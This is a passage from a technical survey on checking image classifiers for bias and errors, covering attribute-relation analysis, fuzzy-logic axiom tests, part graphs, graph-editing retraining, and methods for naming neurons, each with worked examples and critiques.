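For each image, the method estimates how strongly each activation in one layer pushes an attribute's score up or down. Close to that image, the score is roughly a weighted sum,

Y ≈ v · x + β

where x is the list of activations, v the list of weights and β a constant. The weights come from the gradient, which is the rate at which the score changes when an activation changes slightly. A selection step then sets many of the weights to zero, keeping a small number that still reproduce the score well. Zhang and colleagues used the first convolutional layer of AlexNet, because positions in its maps correspond closely to positions in the picture.

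The relation between two attributes is the cosine of their lists of weights. It is 1 if the same activations push both scores the same way, −1 if they push them in opposite ways, and 0 if the scores depend on different activations. Suppose a layer has only four activations, for the eyes, nose, mouth and hair. If the weights are (3, 0, 4, 0) for "smiling" and (3, 0, 0, 4) for "black hair", the cosine is 9 / (5 × 5), or 0.36, which is above 0 only because both scores depend on the eyes.

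Zhang and colleagues trained one network on CelebA, which has over 200,000 photographs of celebrities labelled with 40 attributes, and another on 24 attributes from the SUN collection of 14,000 scenes. For CelebA, they stated relations for 597 of the 780 possible pairs of attributes: 549 unrelated, 18 probably positive, 21 probably negative and 9 definitely negative, such as black hair and blond hair. For SUN, they stated 83 positive and 63 negative relations.

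These labels don't specify what the cosine should be. Zhang and colleagues therefore took the average and spread of the cosines over all pairs with the same label, and used a bell curve with that average and spread as the expected distribution P. They compared it with the distribution Q for one pair across the training images, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

KL = ∫ P log(P/Q)

The divergence is 0 when the two distributions are identical. As a simplified example, suppose P puts 90% of images below a cosine of 0.2 and 10% above it, while Q puts 30% below and 70% above. The divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.3) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.7), or about 0.79.

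Because P comes from the same network, the method can only find pairs that differ from most others with the same label. If a network used the eyes for every attribute, the expected cosine for "unrelated" pairs would be high, and no pair would stand out. Zhang and colleagues assume that the network has learned most pairs well.

### Blind spots and failure modes

"Wearing lipstick" and "double chin" were among the four CelebA attributes with the largest departures from the stated relations, but the network's error rates for them were only 8.1% and 4.5%, compared with an average of 11.1%. Ordinary testing would not have flagged either attribute, because test images tend to share the training images' biases.

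The method sorts suspicious pairs into two groups. A blind spot is a pair that should be related but whose average cosine is close to 0. The CelebA network had five:

- "attractive" had no positive link to earrings, necklaces or neckties (three blind spots)
- "chubby" and "oval face" were not opposed
- "bangs" and "wearing hat" were not opposed

The last is a reasonable complaint, because a hat usually hides a fringe. The first three are more doubtful. Someone checking a network for bias might prefer that it not treat a necktie as evidence of attractiveness. The complaint about oval faces rests on a poorly defined attribute. In *Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values*, Wu, Bezold and colleagues (2022) had two people label faces independently, and their agreement on oval faces, pointed noses and high cheekbones was essentially random. Only 12 of the 40 attributes reached 95% consistency.

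For scenes, the largest blind spot was that the network did not treat "foliage" and "man-made" as opposites. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the training images, many of which contain both. But a photograph of a house and its garden does contain both, so the stated relation may itself be wrong.

A failure mode is a pair of attributes whose learned link conflicts with the stated relation. If the network wrongly treats "smiling" and "black hair" as positively related, it should do badly on smiling people with other hair colours or unsmiling people with black hair. The method picks whichever of these two combinations is rarer in the training data. Zhang and colleagues compared accuracy on these images with accuracy on ordinary images that have just one of the two attribute values.

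The only baseline did not use the network. It took the rarest combination of labels for each pair of attributes and ranked the pairs by entropy, which measures how evenly the images are spread over the combinations.

| Dataset | Failure modes | Accuracy, Zhang's method (ordinary → failure mode) | Drop | Accuracy, baseline (ordinary → failure mode) | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Top 5 | 73.8% → 40.2% | 33.6 points | 74.1% → 60.4% | 13.7 points |
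| CelebA | Top 10 | 72.3% → 46.4% | 25.9 points | 69.2% → 58.9% | 10.4 points |
| CelebA | Top 25 | 67.1% → 49.2% | 17.8 points | 68.2% → 59.8% | 8.5 points |
| SUN | Top 40 | 68.7% → 39.0% | 29.7 points | 63.4% → 35.9% | 27.5 points |
| SUN | Top 50 | 65.7% → 38.9% | 26.9 points | 59.3% → 35.6% | 23.7 points |

On CelebA the method clearly did better than the baseline. For its top five failure modes, the network did worse than a coin toss. On SUN the drops were only slightly larger than the baseline's, and the images the baseline picked were harder for the network. The baseline may also have been weak, because ranking by highest entropy, taken literally, puts the most evenly spread pairs first, where one would expect the least bias.

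Zhang and colleagues also trained 70 networks on data they had deliberately biased by removing some or all of the images in which two chosen attributes had opposite labels. The divergence usually fell as they put these images back, but not in proportion. A small imbalance between "heavy makeup" and "pointy nose" had a large effect on the network, while one between "male" and "oval face" had little, so counting labels is a poor way to judge what a network has learned.

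Some pairs of attributes are hard to label as related or unrelated. Rosy cheeks often go with lipstick because both go with makeup, and neckties go with moustaches because both are more common in men. Zhang and colleagues suggest leaving out a pair if neither label seems safe.

### Turning an axiom into a score

A more direct check is to state a correct axiom, such as "every dog is a mammal", and test whether the network's outputs satisfy it, without examining the evidence behind them. Schwalbe's *Concept Embedding Analysis* (2022) credits a 2018 paper by Roychowdhury and others with such a test. The test requires separate outputs for "dog" and "mammal". If the mammal score is the sum of the scores for dogs, cats and other species, it can never be lower than the dog score, so the axiom holds whatever the network has learned.

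The network's outputs are numbers between 0 and 1, so the test uses fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be partly true. *Regularizing deep networks with prior knowledge* (Roychowdhury, Diligenti and Gori, 2021) lists several ways to calculate the truth of "if a, then b". Łukasiewicz logic uses min(1, 1 − a + b), and product logic uses min(1, b/a). The table applies both formulas to three invented pictures. It also applies ordinary logic, which first converts each score to 0 or 1 using a threshold of 0.5.

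| Picture | Dog score | Mammal score | Ordinary logic | Łukasiewicz | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labrador | 0.80 | 0.60 | True | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Poodle | 0.90 | 0.30 | False | 0.40 | 0.33 |
| Truck | 0.02 | 0.01 | True | 0.99 | 0.50 |

For the Labrador, the graded scores show a slight inconsistency that the threshold hides. The product formula gives the truck a poor score even though the network is nearly certain that the picture shows neither a dog nor a mammal. Schwalbe, Wirth and Schmid (2022), in *Enabling Verification of Deep Neural Networks in Perception Tasks Using Fuzzy Logic*, found that formulas of this type raised many false alarms when the values were small. For product logic, they instead used 1 − a + ab, which gives the truck 0.98.

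An axiom applies to all pictures, and Roychowdhury and colleagues score it by averaging over them, which can hide a serious fault. Suppose ten of 100 test pictures show dogs, and each gets the same scores as the poodle. On the other 90, the dog score is 0, so the axiom scores 1. The Łukasiewicz average is (10 × 0.4 + 90 × 1) / 100, or 0.94, although the network breaks the axiom on every dog. Averaging over the dogs alone gives 0.4. Schwalbe and colleagues recommend restricting the average in this way where possible.

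In their 2021 article, Roychowdhury and colleagues use axioms to improve networks rather than audit them. They wrote 33 rules for CIFAR-10, partly from WordNet, and added outputs for broader classes such as "mammal". Using the rules in training and to adjust the final outputs cut the error rate of a 32-layer ResNet from 7.51% to 6.50%. On CIFAR-100, with 200 rules, the error rate fell from 29.5% to 24.8%. The training also applied the rules to the test images, without their labels, so the gains might be smaller on entirely new images. Roychowdhury and colleagues warn that even a network trained this way may break the rules on new images, which is a good reason to test it afterwards.

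One of their rules is that every bird flies. A network that correctly recognised an ostrich as a flightless bird would break it.

### Contradictory labels

Many axioms about facial attributes can be tested. For example, someone with no beard cannot have a goatee. *Logical Consistency and Greater Descriptive Power for Facial Hair Attribute Learning* (2023) sorts such axioms into three types: at most one attribute in a group can be true, exactly one must be true, or one attribute requires another.

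Wu, Tian and colleagues (2023) found in *LogicNet* that CelebA's labels break some of these axioms. Under the axioms, a moustache is a kind of beard, yet 235 images are labelled both "mustache" and "no beard". Another 1,503 are labelled as showing both baldness and a receding hairline. A network that reproduced the labels perfectly would break the axioms on all of these images because of faults in the data. Wu and colleagues also treat the 139 images labelled as bearded but not male as inconsistent, but some women have beards, so a network could break this axiom and still be correct.

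A network can also satisfy axioms by rarely detecting any attribute, because most of the axioms forbid two attributes from being present together. Wu and colleagues found that earlier training methods had made networks biased towards predicting that attributes were absent. On CelebA, predicting that every attribute is absent is right 76.87% of the time. A test of axioms should therefore also report how often the network detects attributes that are present.

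### Testing concepts inside the network

Many axioms involve things for which the network has no output. Schwalbe and colleagues wanted to test whether "heads and limbs belong to a person" held for two object detectors, which are networks that draw boxes around the objects in a picture. Both detectors had an output for people but none for arms or legs, so the researchers trained small extra models to locate eyes, arms, wrists, legs and ankles from the detectors' internal activations. If these models found a leg where the detector had found no person, the axiom was broken and the system raised an alarm.

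Average consistency was high, at about 0.99 for Mask R-CNN and 0.98 for the smaller EfficientDet D1. The alarms still helped reveal some real faults. EfficientDet missed people whose faces were only slightly hidden, and Mask R-CNN seemed to confuse features of people with those of animals and puppets.

The test worked less well as an automatic warning system. An image with a missed person got a higher alarm score than an image without one in about 70% of random pairs for EfficientDet and 63% for Mask R-CNN, where guessing would give 50%. With one setting for EfficientDet, at least 95% of alarms were correct, but the test could catch as few as 10% of the faulty images. The added models were also imprecise. For Mask R-CNN, the areas they marked as eyes overlapped the true areas by 0.44 on a scale from 0 to 1, and those for wrists by only 0.18. A broken axiom may therefore mean that the added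 model mistook something else for a wrist.

Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues (2024), in *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models*, use CLIP, a network that measures how well a picture matches a caption, instead of training a model for each concept. They learn a conversion from a ResNet-18's activations to CLIP's, which lets them test statements such as "if the network predicts a truck, wheels are more strongly present than ears". They generated 522 such comparisons from labelled images in ten classes.

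The researchers also searched for counterexamples with a solver, a program that finds values satisfying a set of equations and inequalities. Within a chosen range of activations, the solver looks for a combination that the network would classify as a truck even though ears score higher than wheels. If there is none, the statement that wheels score at least as high as ears in trucks is proved for that range. The statements tested held only in small ranges, and some of the ranges without violations contained just one possible input. Many counterexamples probably correspond to no real picture. The proofs also depend on the conversion to CLIP, which is only approximate.

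More recent work also brings logic into image recognition. *Learning to Reason* (2026) uses fuzzy logic, and *A neurosymbolic Approach with Epistemic Deep Learning for Hierarchical Image Classification* (2026) deals with hierarchies of classes.

### What these checks can find

Axioms can be tested directly on a network's outputs, without a surrogate. If the network gives a high score to both "plant" and "amphibian" for the same picture, the contradiction is in its outputs and cannot come from a clustering or naming step. Semantic adequacy, by contrast, scores a tree that an extraction method has built.

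But the outputs can satisfy an axiom for the wrong reasons. Suppose a network recognises both dogs and mammals by the grass around them. A dog on a lawn scores 0.9 for "dog" and 0.95 for "mammal", and a dog on a sofa scores 0.1 for both. The axiom that every dog is a mammal holds fully in both cases. Checking concepts inside the network has the same weakness, since its activations can strongly represent wheels even if it recognises trucks by the road.

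Zhang's method can find some of these faults because it compares the evidence, but it would miss others. For example, if a network used the nose for "smiling" and the eyes for "black hair", both kinds of evidence would be wrong, but the cosine would still be near 0, as expected for unrelated attributes.

Both approaches also require someone to think of the right relation to state. Few people would have thought to write an axiom about the word "portable" on an X-ray, but extracted rules could reveal that relation even if nobody suspected it.

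## Graphs of object parts that people can read and edit

ERIC, NeSyFOLD and Horta's co-activation graphs discard the positions in a filter's map, so they can't represent a relation such as "the wheels are below the ladder". Discarding positions also hides filters that respond to different things in different places. Quanshi Zhang, who led the work on attributes such as smiling and black hair, also developed a graph that keeps the positions. Later researchers trained a similar graph to imitate a classifier, then let people edit the graph to change the classifier.

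### Splitting a filter into parts

*Interpreting CNN Knowledge Via An Explanatory Graph* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a filter that responds to both the head and the neck of a horse. On one picture, the filter's feature map might peak at the head, the neck and a fence in the background. The explanatory graph, which is built without anyone labeling parts, has a separate node for each recurring part and is meant to leave out the fence.

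The method distinguishes parts from noise by their layout. It assumes that when a peak marks a real part, filters for neighbouring parts also respond, at a fairly constant distance from it. The graph has one layer for each of several convolutional layers, and each node is linked to the 15 nodes in the layer above whose positions best predict its own. Horta's links only require two neurons to be active on the same images.

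Learning starts at the top layer, where the patterns are large, and works down to smaller ones. Suppose a horse's ear usually appears 10 pixels to the left of the centre of its head. If the head is at position 60 in a new picture, the ear should be near 50. A peak at 51 fits the ear's node, while a peak at 90 must be another part or noise.

To sort all the peaks at once, the method fits a mixture model, which treats a set of points as coming from several overlapping bell curves. Here each bell curve is one part. The probability of a filter's map X is

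P(X) = ∏ₓ [ Σ_V P(V) · P(pₓ | V) ]^F(x)

where x runs over the positions in the map, pₓ is the matching position in the picture, and F(x) is the strength of the activation there. V runs over the filter's parts, plus one extra component that absorbs noise. P(V) is the same for all of them. P(pₓ | V) is highest where the linked nodes in the layer above predict the part, as the head does for the ear. Because F(x) is an exponent, strong activations count for more than weak ones.

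The method then works out which part best explains each activation and adjusts the parts' usual positions and links to fit the activations better. It repeats these two steps 20 times for each layer.

The user, not the method, sets the number of parts. For VGG-16, Zhang and colleagues allowed 40 parts for each filter in the two lower layers they used and 20 in the two upper ones. With 512 filters in each layer, that makes 61,440 nodes. Their drawing of the graph shows 1% of the nodes and 10% of those nodes' links. A person can look at the image patches that match one node but cannot read the whole graph.

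### Finding heads with the graph

A node's distance from a bird's head should vary much less between pictures if the node always matches the beak than if it sometimes matches the tail. Zhang and colleagues measured this variation in distance from the head, back and tail, as a fraction of the picture's diagonal. For VGG-16, it averaged 0.064 for the graph's nodes and 0.140 for the original filters. For a 152-layer ResNet, the figures were 0.086 and 0.135.

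Part of this improvement is built in, because the method looks for patterns with a stable layout and the test gives stable patterns higher scores. Human raters provided more independent evidence. They counted how many of a node's best matches showed the same part, and found the nodes more consistent than the filters.

In the main test, the method had to find animals' heads after seeing only three labelled examples per category. It picked nodes that matched near the labelled heads, recorded each node's distance from the head, and used those distances to locate heads in new pictures. The table gives the average distance between the predicted and true positions, scaled to make pictures comparable. The middle column is for a similar model that used part labels to choose its patterns.

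| Pictures | Explanatory graph | Patterns chosen with part labels | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds (CUB200-2011) | 0.086 | 0.092 | 0.233 |
| Six kinds of animal (Pascal VOC Part) | 0.177 | 0.177 | 0.244 |
| 30 kinds of animal (ILSVRC Animal-Part) | 0.125 | 0.134 | 0.184 |

*Explanatory Graphs for CNNs* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2018), a longer version of the article, adds a stricter test. It counts a prediction as correct only if the overlap between the predicted and true boxes is at least half of their combined area. On this test, the graph succeeded on 20.3% of the Pascal pictures and 39.1% of the ILSVRC ones, compared with 15.5% and 31.9% for the best alternatives. The graph is at a disadvantage on this test because it predicts only the centre of a head, not its size.

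These results show that the filters contain usable information about parts, but not that the network uses those parts to classify images. The nodes cover an animal fairly evenly, whereas a heat map of what most affects the class score covers only a few parts of it. The graph is also meant to leave out backgrounds. If a network recognised boats by the water, its explanatory graph would probably still consist of boat parts, and a reader would miss the bias. Zhang and colleagues call the graph "just a rough representation of CNN knowledge" and say that textures remain hard to separate.

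### A second network that imitates the first

The visual reasoning explanation framework (VRX) uses much smaller graphs and connects them to the classification. In *A Peek Into the Reasoning of Neural Networks*, Ge, Xiao and colleagues (2021) start by cutting pictures of a class into patches and running these through the trained network. They group patches with similar activations into visual concepts, such as "wheel" or "ladder", and keep the few that matter most to the class (four in their examples).

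With only 50 pictures of ambulances, most of these concepts were background. Ge and colleagues therefore mask each picture first, leaving only the regions that most affect the class score. They do this to keep the concepts on the object, but it may also hide a bias. Background that the network relies on heavily can still remain after masking.

Next, VRX turns each picture into several graphs, one for each class under consideration. If the classes are fire engine, ambulance and school bus, it looks for the four concepts of each class. Each concept is a node, with a placeholder if no patch resembles it. Within a graph, links run both ways between every pair of the four nodes, and each link records the positions of its two patches.

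A graph neural network then classifies the picture from these graphs. This is a network in which each node repeatedly updates its list of numbers using the lists of the nodes linked to it. The update is

fᵢ′ = W₁fᵢ + Σⱼ W₃ [ eⱼᵢW₂fⱼ , posⱼᵢ ]

where fᵢ is the list for node i, posⱼᵢ describes the positions, and the brackets join two lists end to end. W₁, W₂ and W₃ are tables of learned weights that all classes share. The single number eⱼᵢ is a learned weight for the link from concept j to concept i, and each class has its own. After three rounds of updates, a final layer combines all the graphs into class scores.

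The graph network is trained by distillation, with the original classifier as the teacher. The loss is the sum of the absolute differences between the two networks' outputs, after both are put on the same scale. For example, if the classifier gives three classes 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the graph network gives them 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the loss is 0.2. Ge and colleagues also masked concepts at random during training so that the graph network would learn how the classifier responds when a part is missing.

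They compare the two networks' predictions in a chart and describe the outputs for one school bus as nearly identical, but they don't report overall fidelity, so readers can't tell how often the graph network behind an explanation disagrees with the classifier. The loss also doesn't make the graph network reach its answers in the same way as the classifier.

Finally, VRX calculates how much each concept and link contributed to each class score, with negative contributions counting against the class. It computes these contributions from the graph network's gradients, so they describe the classifier only as far as that network imitates it faithfully.

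### Swapping the wheels of a fire engine

Ge and colleagues tested some of these explanations on the original classifier. Xception, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, had classified a fire engine as an ambulance. According to VRX, the patch with the wheels counted against "fire engine" and in favour of "ambulance". When the researchers replaced it with a wheel patch from another fire engine, Xception classified the image correctly. Putting random patches in the same place did not correct the mistake, and neither did replacing patches that VRX had already rated as good.

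They repeated this on 119 misclassified pictures:

| Change to the picture | Still misclassified |
|---|---|
| None | 119 |
| Random patches in place of the bad ones | 117 |
| Other good patches in place of the good ones | 115 |
| Good patches in place of the bad ones, guided by VRX | 5 |

This is much better evidence than the match between outputs, because the researchers changed the picture and the classifier's own answer changed. However, a patch that strongly resembles a fire engine might correct the mistake wherever it is pasted, by adding evidence for the right class. Pasting the good wheels somewhere else and leaving the bad ones in place would test this.

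The results also cast some doubt on VRX's findings about layout. VRX attributed 108 of the 119 errors to both the parts and their arrangement. But if the corrections only swapped patches, as in the fire engine example, then changing the parts fixed nearly all of these errors without changing the arrangement.

Ge and colleagues tested layout separately with toy vehicles photographed from different angles. They trained a ResNet-18 on 1,000 pictures each of buses, military vehicles and tanks, but showed each class in only one pose. On test pictures with all three poses, its accuracy was 50%. According to VRX, in most of the mistakes the parts supported the correct class but their arrangement counted against that class.

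The researchers then added 450 pictures of military vehicles in all three poses, and accuracy rose to 60%. Adding 450 pictures in only the original pose left accuracy at 50%. The explanation was therefore consistent with the real fault, but the researchers knew what to look for because they had created that fault. Anyone who had seen the training pictures could have suggested the same remedy.

### Editing the graph and retraining the network

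*The two-way knowledge interaction interface between humans and neural networks* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2024) gives each class one general graph of four concepts and their links, which people can edit. They can replace a concept that is background or that many classes share, add a link, or delete one that seems unreasonable.

A new graph network then learns to classify pictures using the edited graphs. Unlike the one in VRX, it learns from the correct labels and covers only the classes whose graphs someone has edited. The last step trains a copy of the original network, called the student, with the graph network as its teacher for the edited classes and the original network as its teacher for the rest.

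To combine the two teachers, the method keeps the original network's total probability for the edited classes and divides it up as the graph network suggests. Suppose the original gives three edited classes 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and all the others 0.4 together. If the graph network gives the three classes 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the combined probabilities are 0.42, 0.12 and 0.06, and the others keep their 0.4. The student's loss is

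L = −α Σ_c p_c log q_c − β Σ_c g_c log q_c

where p_c is the combined probability of class c, q_c is the student's, and g_c is 1 for the correct class and 0 for all others. The settings α and β balance the teachers against the labels. A further setting, the temperature, controls how evenly the probabilities in the first term are spread.

He and colleagues tried this on a VGG-16 that classified 30 kinds of military vehicles and ships, with 70 training and 70 test pictures of each. It often confused three aircraft carriers, so they edited those graphs:

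- For the Type 001, they replaced a piece of background with the island, the tower on a carrier's deck. They also deleted the link from the deck to the railing.
- For the Type 002, they deleted the link from the front of the cabin to the island and added links both ways between the front of the cabin and the edge of the deck.
- For the Admiral Kuznetsov, they replaced the edge of the deck with the hull number.

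| Class | Original network | Retrained without edits | Retrained with edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type 001 | 69% | 69% | 74% |
| Type 002 | 71% | 70% | 76% |
| Admiral Kuznetsov | 59% | 58% | 66% |

Average accuracy on the other 27 classes hardly changed, going from 89.3% to 89.7%. The control in the middle column shows that the extra training alone did not help. But the whole gain is about 12 more correct pictures out of 210, and the experiment does not include random edits for comparison.

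The hull number is an odd choice for removing bias. The Admiral Kuznetsov is a single ship, so its number identifies it very well. But the number is a written marking, like the word "portable" on an X-ray, and a network that relied on it could fail when the number was hidden or repainted.

An undated manuscript, *A Graphical Framework for Knowledge Exchange between Humans and Neural Networks*, applies nearly the same method to more tasks. In GoogLeNet's graphs, one of the four main concepts for "school bus" was background foliage, and one of those for "zebra" was grass. Accuracy on the vehicle classes rose from 68.78% to 72.28% when people with a background in machine learning edited the graphs, and to 71.13% when 22 students without that background did. On six smaller tasks, from cat breeds to buildings, accuracy on the edited classes rose by 3 to 10 points. The editing took about a minute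 per class.

### Whether the network had used what people changed

Higher accuracy does not prove that the edits removed a bias. The island is probably a better feature than the background for telling similar carriers apart, so a graph network that uses it may be a better teacher, and the student may improve, even if the original network never relied on the background. Like Ngan's first student network, this one may also continue to use the background, because it is never given the graph. NeSyBiCor at least penalises the activations of the filters themselves.

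The original network gives some evidence for concepts such as the foliage, because the extraction ranks concepts by how much they affect that network's class score. Foliage near the top of the list is therefore a reasonable sign of bias. Neither He and colleagues nor the manuscript reports testing this directly, for example by replacing the trees behind school buses with a plain wall.

The evidence for links is weaker. The link from the deck to the railing exists only in the graph network, and a different set of link weights might imitate the original classifier equally well. Deleting the link corrects the graph network, but it is unclear what, if anything, it corrects in the classifier.

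The toy vehicle experiment again provides the best evidence for editing relations, because the researchers had planted the fault. In a version with 400 training pictures per class, users in the study saw that the parts were right but their arrangement was misleading. They deleted every link, and the retrained network became more accurate. This supports the general finding that arrangement was the problem, but it does not show that the graph can identify a particular relation the network uses.

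### What a reader can see in a graph network

A graph of four labelled parts is easy to read, but the graph neural network that processes it is not. In *Subgraph Concept Networks*, Magister, Norcliffe and colleagues (2026) call the reasoning of such networks complex and say many consider it opaque. Even when graph networks have built-in explanations, researchers have had to check whether these match the computation, as in *How Faithful are Self-Explainable GNNs?* (2023).

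In VRX, each node starts as a list of 2,048 numbers, which the first update reduces to 64. That step alone uses a table, W₁, of 131,072 weights. A reader sees the four concepts, their positions, the 12 links between them and their contributions, but not the intermediate calculations.

The link weights can also mislead because the network multiplies them by other numbers. A large weight on a weak signal may matter less than a small weight on a strong one (2 × 0.1 = 0.2, but 0.5 × 1 = 0.5). The contribution scores take the signals into account, so they are a better guide for a particular picture. *Beyond Heatmaps* (2026) also ranks concepts by gradients, but its scores are never negative, so they show how much a concept matters but not whether it counts for or against the class.

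Other recent work builds graphs from the original network, so the results don't depend on how well a second network has learned to imitate its reasoning. *Visual Concept Connectome (VCC)* (2024) finds concepts at each layer and estimates the strength of the connections between them. *From Local to Global to Mechanistic* (2026) uses a graph between layers to trace why a network classified a tiger cat as a boxer dog. Features in the lower half of the picture supported "tiger cat", but a feature in the upper part supported "boxer dog" and outweighed them. These graphs can still contain badly identified concepts.

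*Concept-Based Mechanistic Interpretability Using Structured Knowledge Graphs* (2025) compares the network with its training data. Its graph links classes to concepts, with green for associations that are strong in both the data and the network, blue for those strong only in the data, and red for those strong only in the network. Green links can also reflect bias, not just red ones. If school buses often appear in front of trees in the training pictures, and the network has learned to rely on the trees, the link between school buses and trees will be green.

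## Whether the names given to neurons are right

The rule "if the bed filter is active, the room is a bedroom" can match a network's answers perfectly even if the filter has nothing to do with beds. Shuffling the names of all the filters wouldn't change how the rules classify any image, so fidelity doesn't depend on the names. But a reader looking for biases sees only the names, so someone has to check them separately.

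### Naming a filter by where it is active

*Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) introduced the best-known automatic method for naming filters. It uses a large collection of images labelled for objects, parts, scenes, textures, materials and colours. For each filter, the method keeps only the areas of highest activation and compares them with the labelled areas for each concept, using intersection over union (the shared area divided by the combined area) across the whole collection. The filter gets the name of the concept with the highest score, if that score is above 0.04. This threshold is low, so a filter can get a concept's name even if most of its active area lies outside the areas labelled with that concept.

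NeSyFOLD's naming score favours large surfaces such as walls. Intersection over union can instead favour small objects, which can make an unbiased filter look biased. Suppose a filter responds to the round burners on a stove, which are good evidence for a kitchen. In the labelled images, its active areas total 300 pixels, with 240 on burners and 60 on clocks, which are also round. Burners have no label of their own and are labelled only as part of whole stoves, which cover 6,000 pixels. The clocks cover 100 pixels. Intersection over union is therefore about 0.04 for stoves and 0.18 for clocks, so the filter would be named after clocks even though it responds mostly to burners.

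- The score for "stove" is 240 / (300 + 6,000 − 240), or 0.04.
- The score for "clock" is 60 / (300 + 100 − 60), or 0.18.

The method therefore names the filter "clock", and the extracted rule becomes "if there is a clock, it is a kitchen". A reader would reasonably call that a bias and might retrain the network to ignore the filter, which would remove good evidence. Painting over the clocks in some kitchen pictures and the burners in others would reveal the mistake.

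Bau and colleagues also asked whether naming single filters makes sense at all. If a network spread its concepts over many filters at random, random mixtures of filters would match concepts as well as single filters do, but they do not. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), a longer article on the method, reports that single units are significantly more interpretable than expected by chance. This supports naming filters in general but does not confirm any particular name.

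### Searching two million classes for a description

Pascal Hitzler's team at Kansas State University names neurons without using marked areas. In *Understanding CNN Hidden Neuron Activations Using Structured Background Knowledge and Deductive Reasoning* (2023), Dalal, Sarker and colleagues trained a ResNet on ten kinds of scene from ADE20k, and it classified 86% of the validation images correctly. They studied a layer of 64 neurons near the output. Each neuron outputs one number per image instead of a map, so it has no active area to compare with a marked one.

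They ran 1,370 images through the network and recorded each neuron's highest activation. Images that activated a neuron to at least 80% of its highest value were its positive examples, and those at 20% or below were its negative examples. They matched the objects labelled in each image to a hierarchy of about two million classes taken from Wikipedia. A program called ECII then searched the hierarchy for a class or combination of classes that fits the positive examples but not the negative ones. This search is called concept induction. For neuron 1, the best description was "crosswalk".

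ECII ranks descriptions by coverage:

coverage = (positives that fit + negatives that don't fit) / all examples

High coverage doesn't show that a neuron's description is right. Every active neuron got a description with a coverage above 0.96, but if a neuron has 5 positive examples and 995 negative ones, a description that fits no image has a coverage of 0.995. Neuron 60's description, "paper towels and jar", had a coverage of 0.999, yet none of the 87 new images found with those words activated the neuron.

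### Testing the names on new images

Dalal and colleagues tested every name on new images, which they found by searching Google Images for that name. They set aside a fifth of the results and ran the rest through the network. They counted a name as confirmed if at least 80% of its images activated the neuron. For "crosswalk", 165 of 186 images (88.7%) did.

They then used the images they had set aside to compare the neuron's activations on images found with its name and images found with other names. The Mann–Whitney test ranks all the images by activation and checks whether one group tends to rank higher. Suppose three crosswalk images have activations of 5, 4 and 2, and three other images have 3, 0 and 0. If each crosswalk image is paired with each other image, the crosswalk image has the higher activation in eight of the nine pairs, when four or five would be expected by chance. In the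 actual test, the average activation was 4.17 for 47 crosswalk images and 0.67 for the others, and the probability of such a difference by chance was below 0.00001.

Fourteen of the 64 neurons never activated. Twenty of the other 50 had names that passed the 80% check, and 19 of these also passed the Mann–Whitney test. The exception was neuron 0, "building", which activated on 81% of building images and 73% of non-building images.

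The 80% check was probably much weaker than the 2023 paper suggests. Dalal and colleagues write that an image activates a neuron if it reaches 80% of the neuron's highest activation, which is 8.72 for neuron 1. They report that 43 of the 47 crosswalk images reached this threshold. The average activation would then be at least 43 × 8.72 / 47, or 7.98, but the reported average is 4.17. The team's 2026 article lists the same kind of figures in a column for any activation above zero, which is probably the threshold they had used all along. If so, a confirmed name means only that at least 80% of the images produced some activation in the neuron.

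A name can also pass both tests and still hide a bias. Suppose a filter responds to warm lamplight, and the network uses that filter to recognise bedrooms. Photographs of beds on the web are often staged with the lamps on, so 170 of 200 pictures (85%) found with the word "bed" activate the filter. Pictures of streets and kitchens activate it far less, so the name "bed" passes. Naming by overlap could give the same result, because the light falls on the bedspread. The rule "if there is a bed, it is a bedroom" looks correct, but the network will miss bedrooms in daylight and may classify a lamplit restaurant as a bedroom. To find the fault, someone would have to test pictures of beds in daylight and of lamplit rooms without beds.

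### Three sources of names for the same neurons

Dalal, Rayan and colleagues (2024), in *On the Value of Labeled Data and Symbolic Methods*, compared concept induction with two other ways of naming the same neurons. One, CLIP-Dissect, uses CLIP, the network that matches pictures with text, to pick from 20,000 common English words, and doesn't need images with labelled objects. For the other, the team gave GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, lists of the objects in a neuron's positive examples and in some of its negative ones, and asked which objects or scenes set the positive examples apart.

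| Method | Neurons whose names passed the 80% check | Neurons whose names also passed the Mann–Whitney test | Different names among these |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept induction | 20 | 19 | 18 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 8 | 8 | 5 |
| GPT-4 | 27 | 25 | 14 |

The last column is a count of the names in the published tables. Dalal and colleagues' own counts are 19, 5 and 12. They conclude that concept induction did best. It did produce the most varied names, but GPT-4 named more neurons successfully.

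However, many of GPT-4's names were scenes, such as "bathroom" or "street scene". The network had learned to distinguish bathrooms from streets, so we would expect neurons near its output to do the same. A rule that recognises bathrooms by a "bathroom" neuron mostly repeats the class label, like the rules for class-specific filters. A name like "flusher and soap dish", which came from concept induction, would be more useful if it were right.

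The tests often can't determine which name is right. For neuron 43, concept induction gave "central reservation" (the strip between the two sides of a main road), CLIP-Dissect gave "highways" and GPT-4 gave "outdoor urban scene". All three names passed. Both "crosswalk" and "street scene" passed for neuron 1, since most pictures of crosswalks are also pictures of streets. Pictures of streets with the crosswalk painted out would separate the two. Among images that activated neuron 1 but weren't labelled with its name, Dalal and colleagues found several of other parts of roads and several of bushes or plants.

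The names people prefer are not necessarily more accurate, either. In *Toward a Neurosymbolic Understanding of Hidden Neuron Activations* (Dalal, Rayan and colleagues, 2026), 265 participants chose between descriptions of how two sets of photographs differed. They chose descriptions written by people over those from concept induction 83% of the time, and GPT-4's over those from concept induction 63% of the time. But the descriptions were of photographs, not neurons, so the study doesn't show which method names neurons correctly.

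### How often a neuron activates without its concept

The 2026 article also measures how often neurons activate on images that lack the named concept, using several thresholds, shown in the table as percentages of the neuron's highest activation. Where a row lists several neurons, all of them had to be active.

| Name | Neurons | Images with the concept, any activation | Other images, any activation | Other images, above 20% | Other images, above 40% | Other images, above 60% |
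|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crosswalk | 1 | 88.8% | 28.2% | 6.8% | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| Building | 0 | 89.0% | 72.3% | 39.6% | 12.0% | 2.3% |
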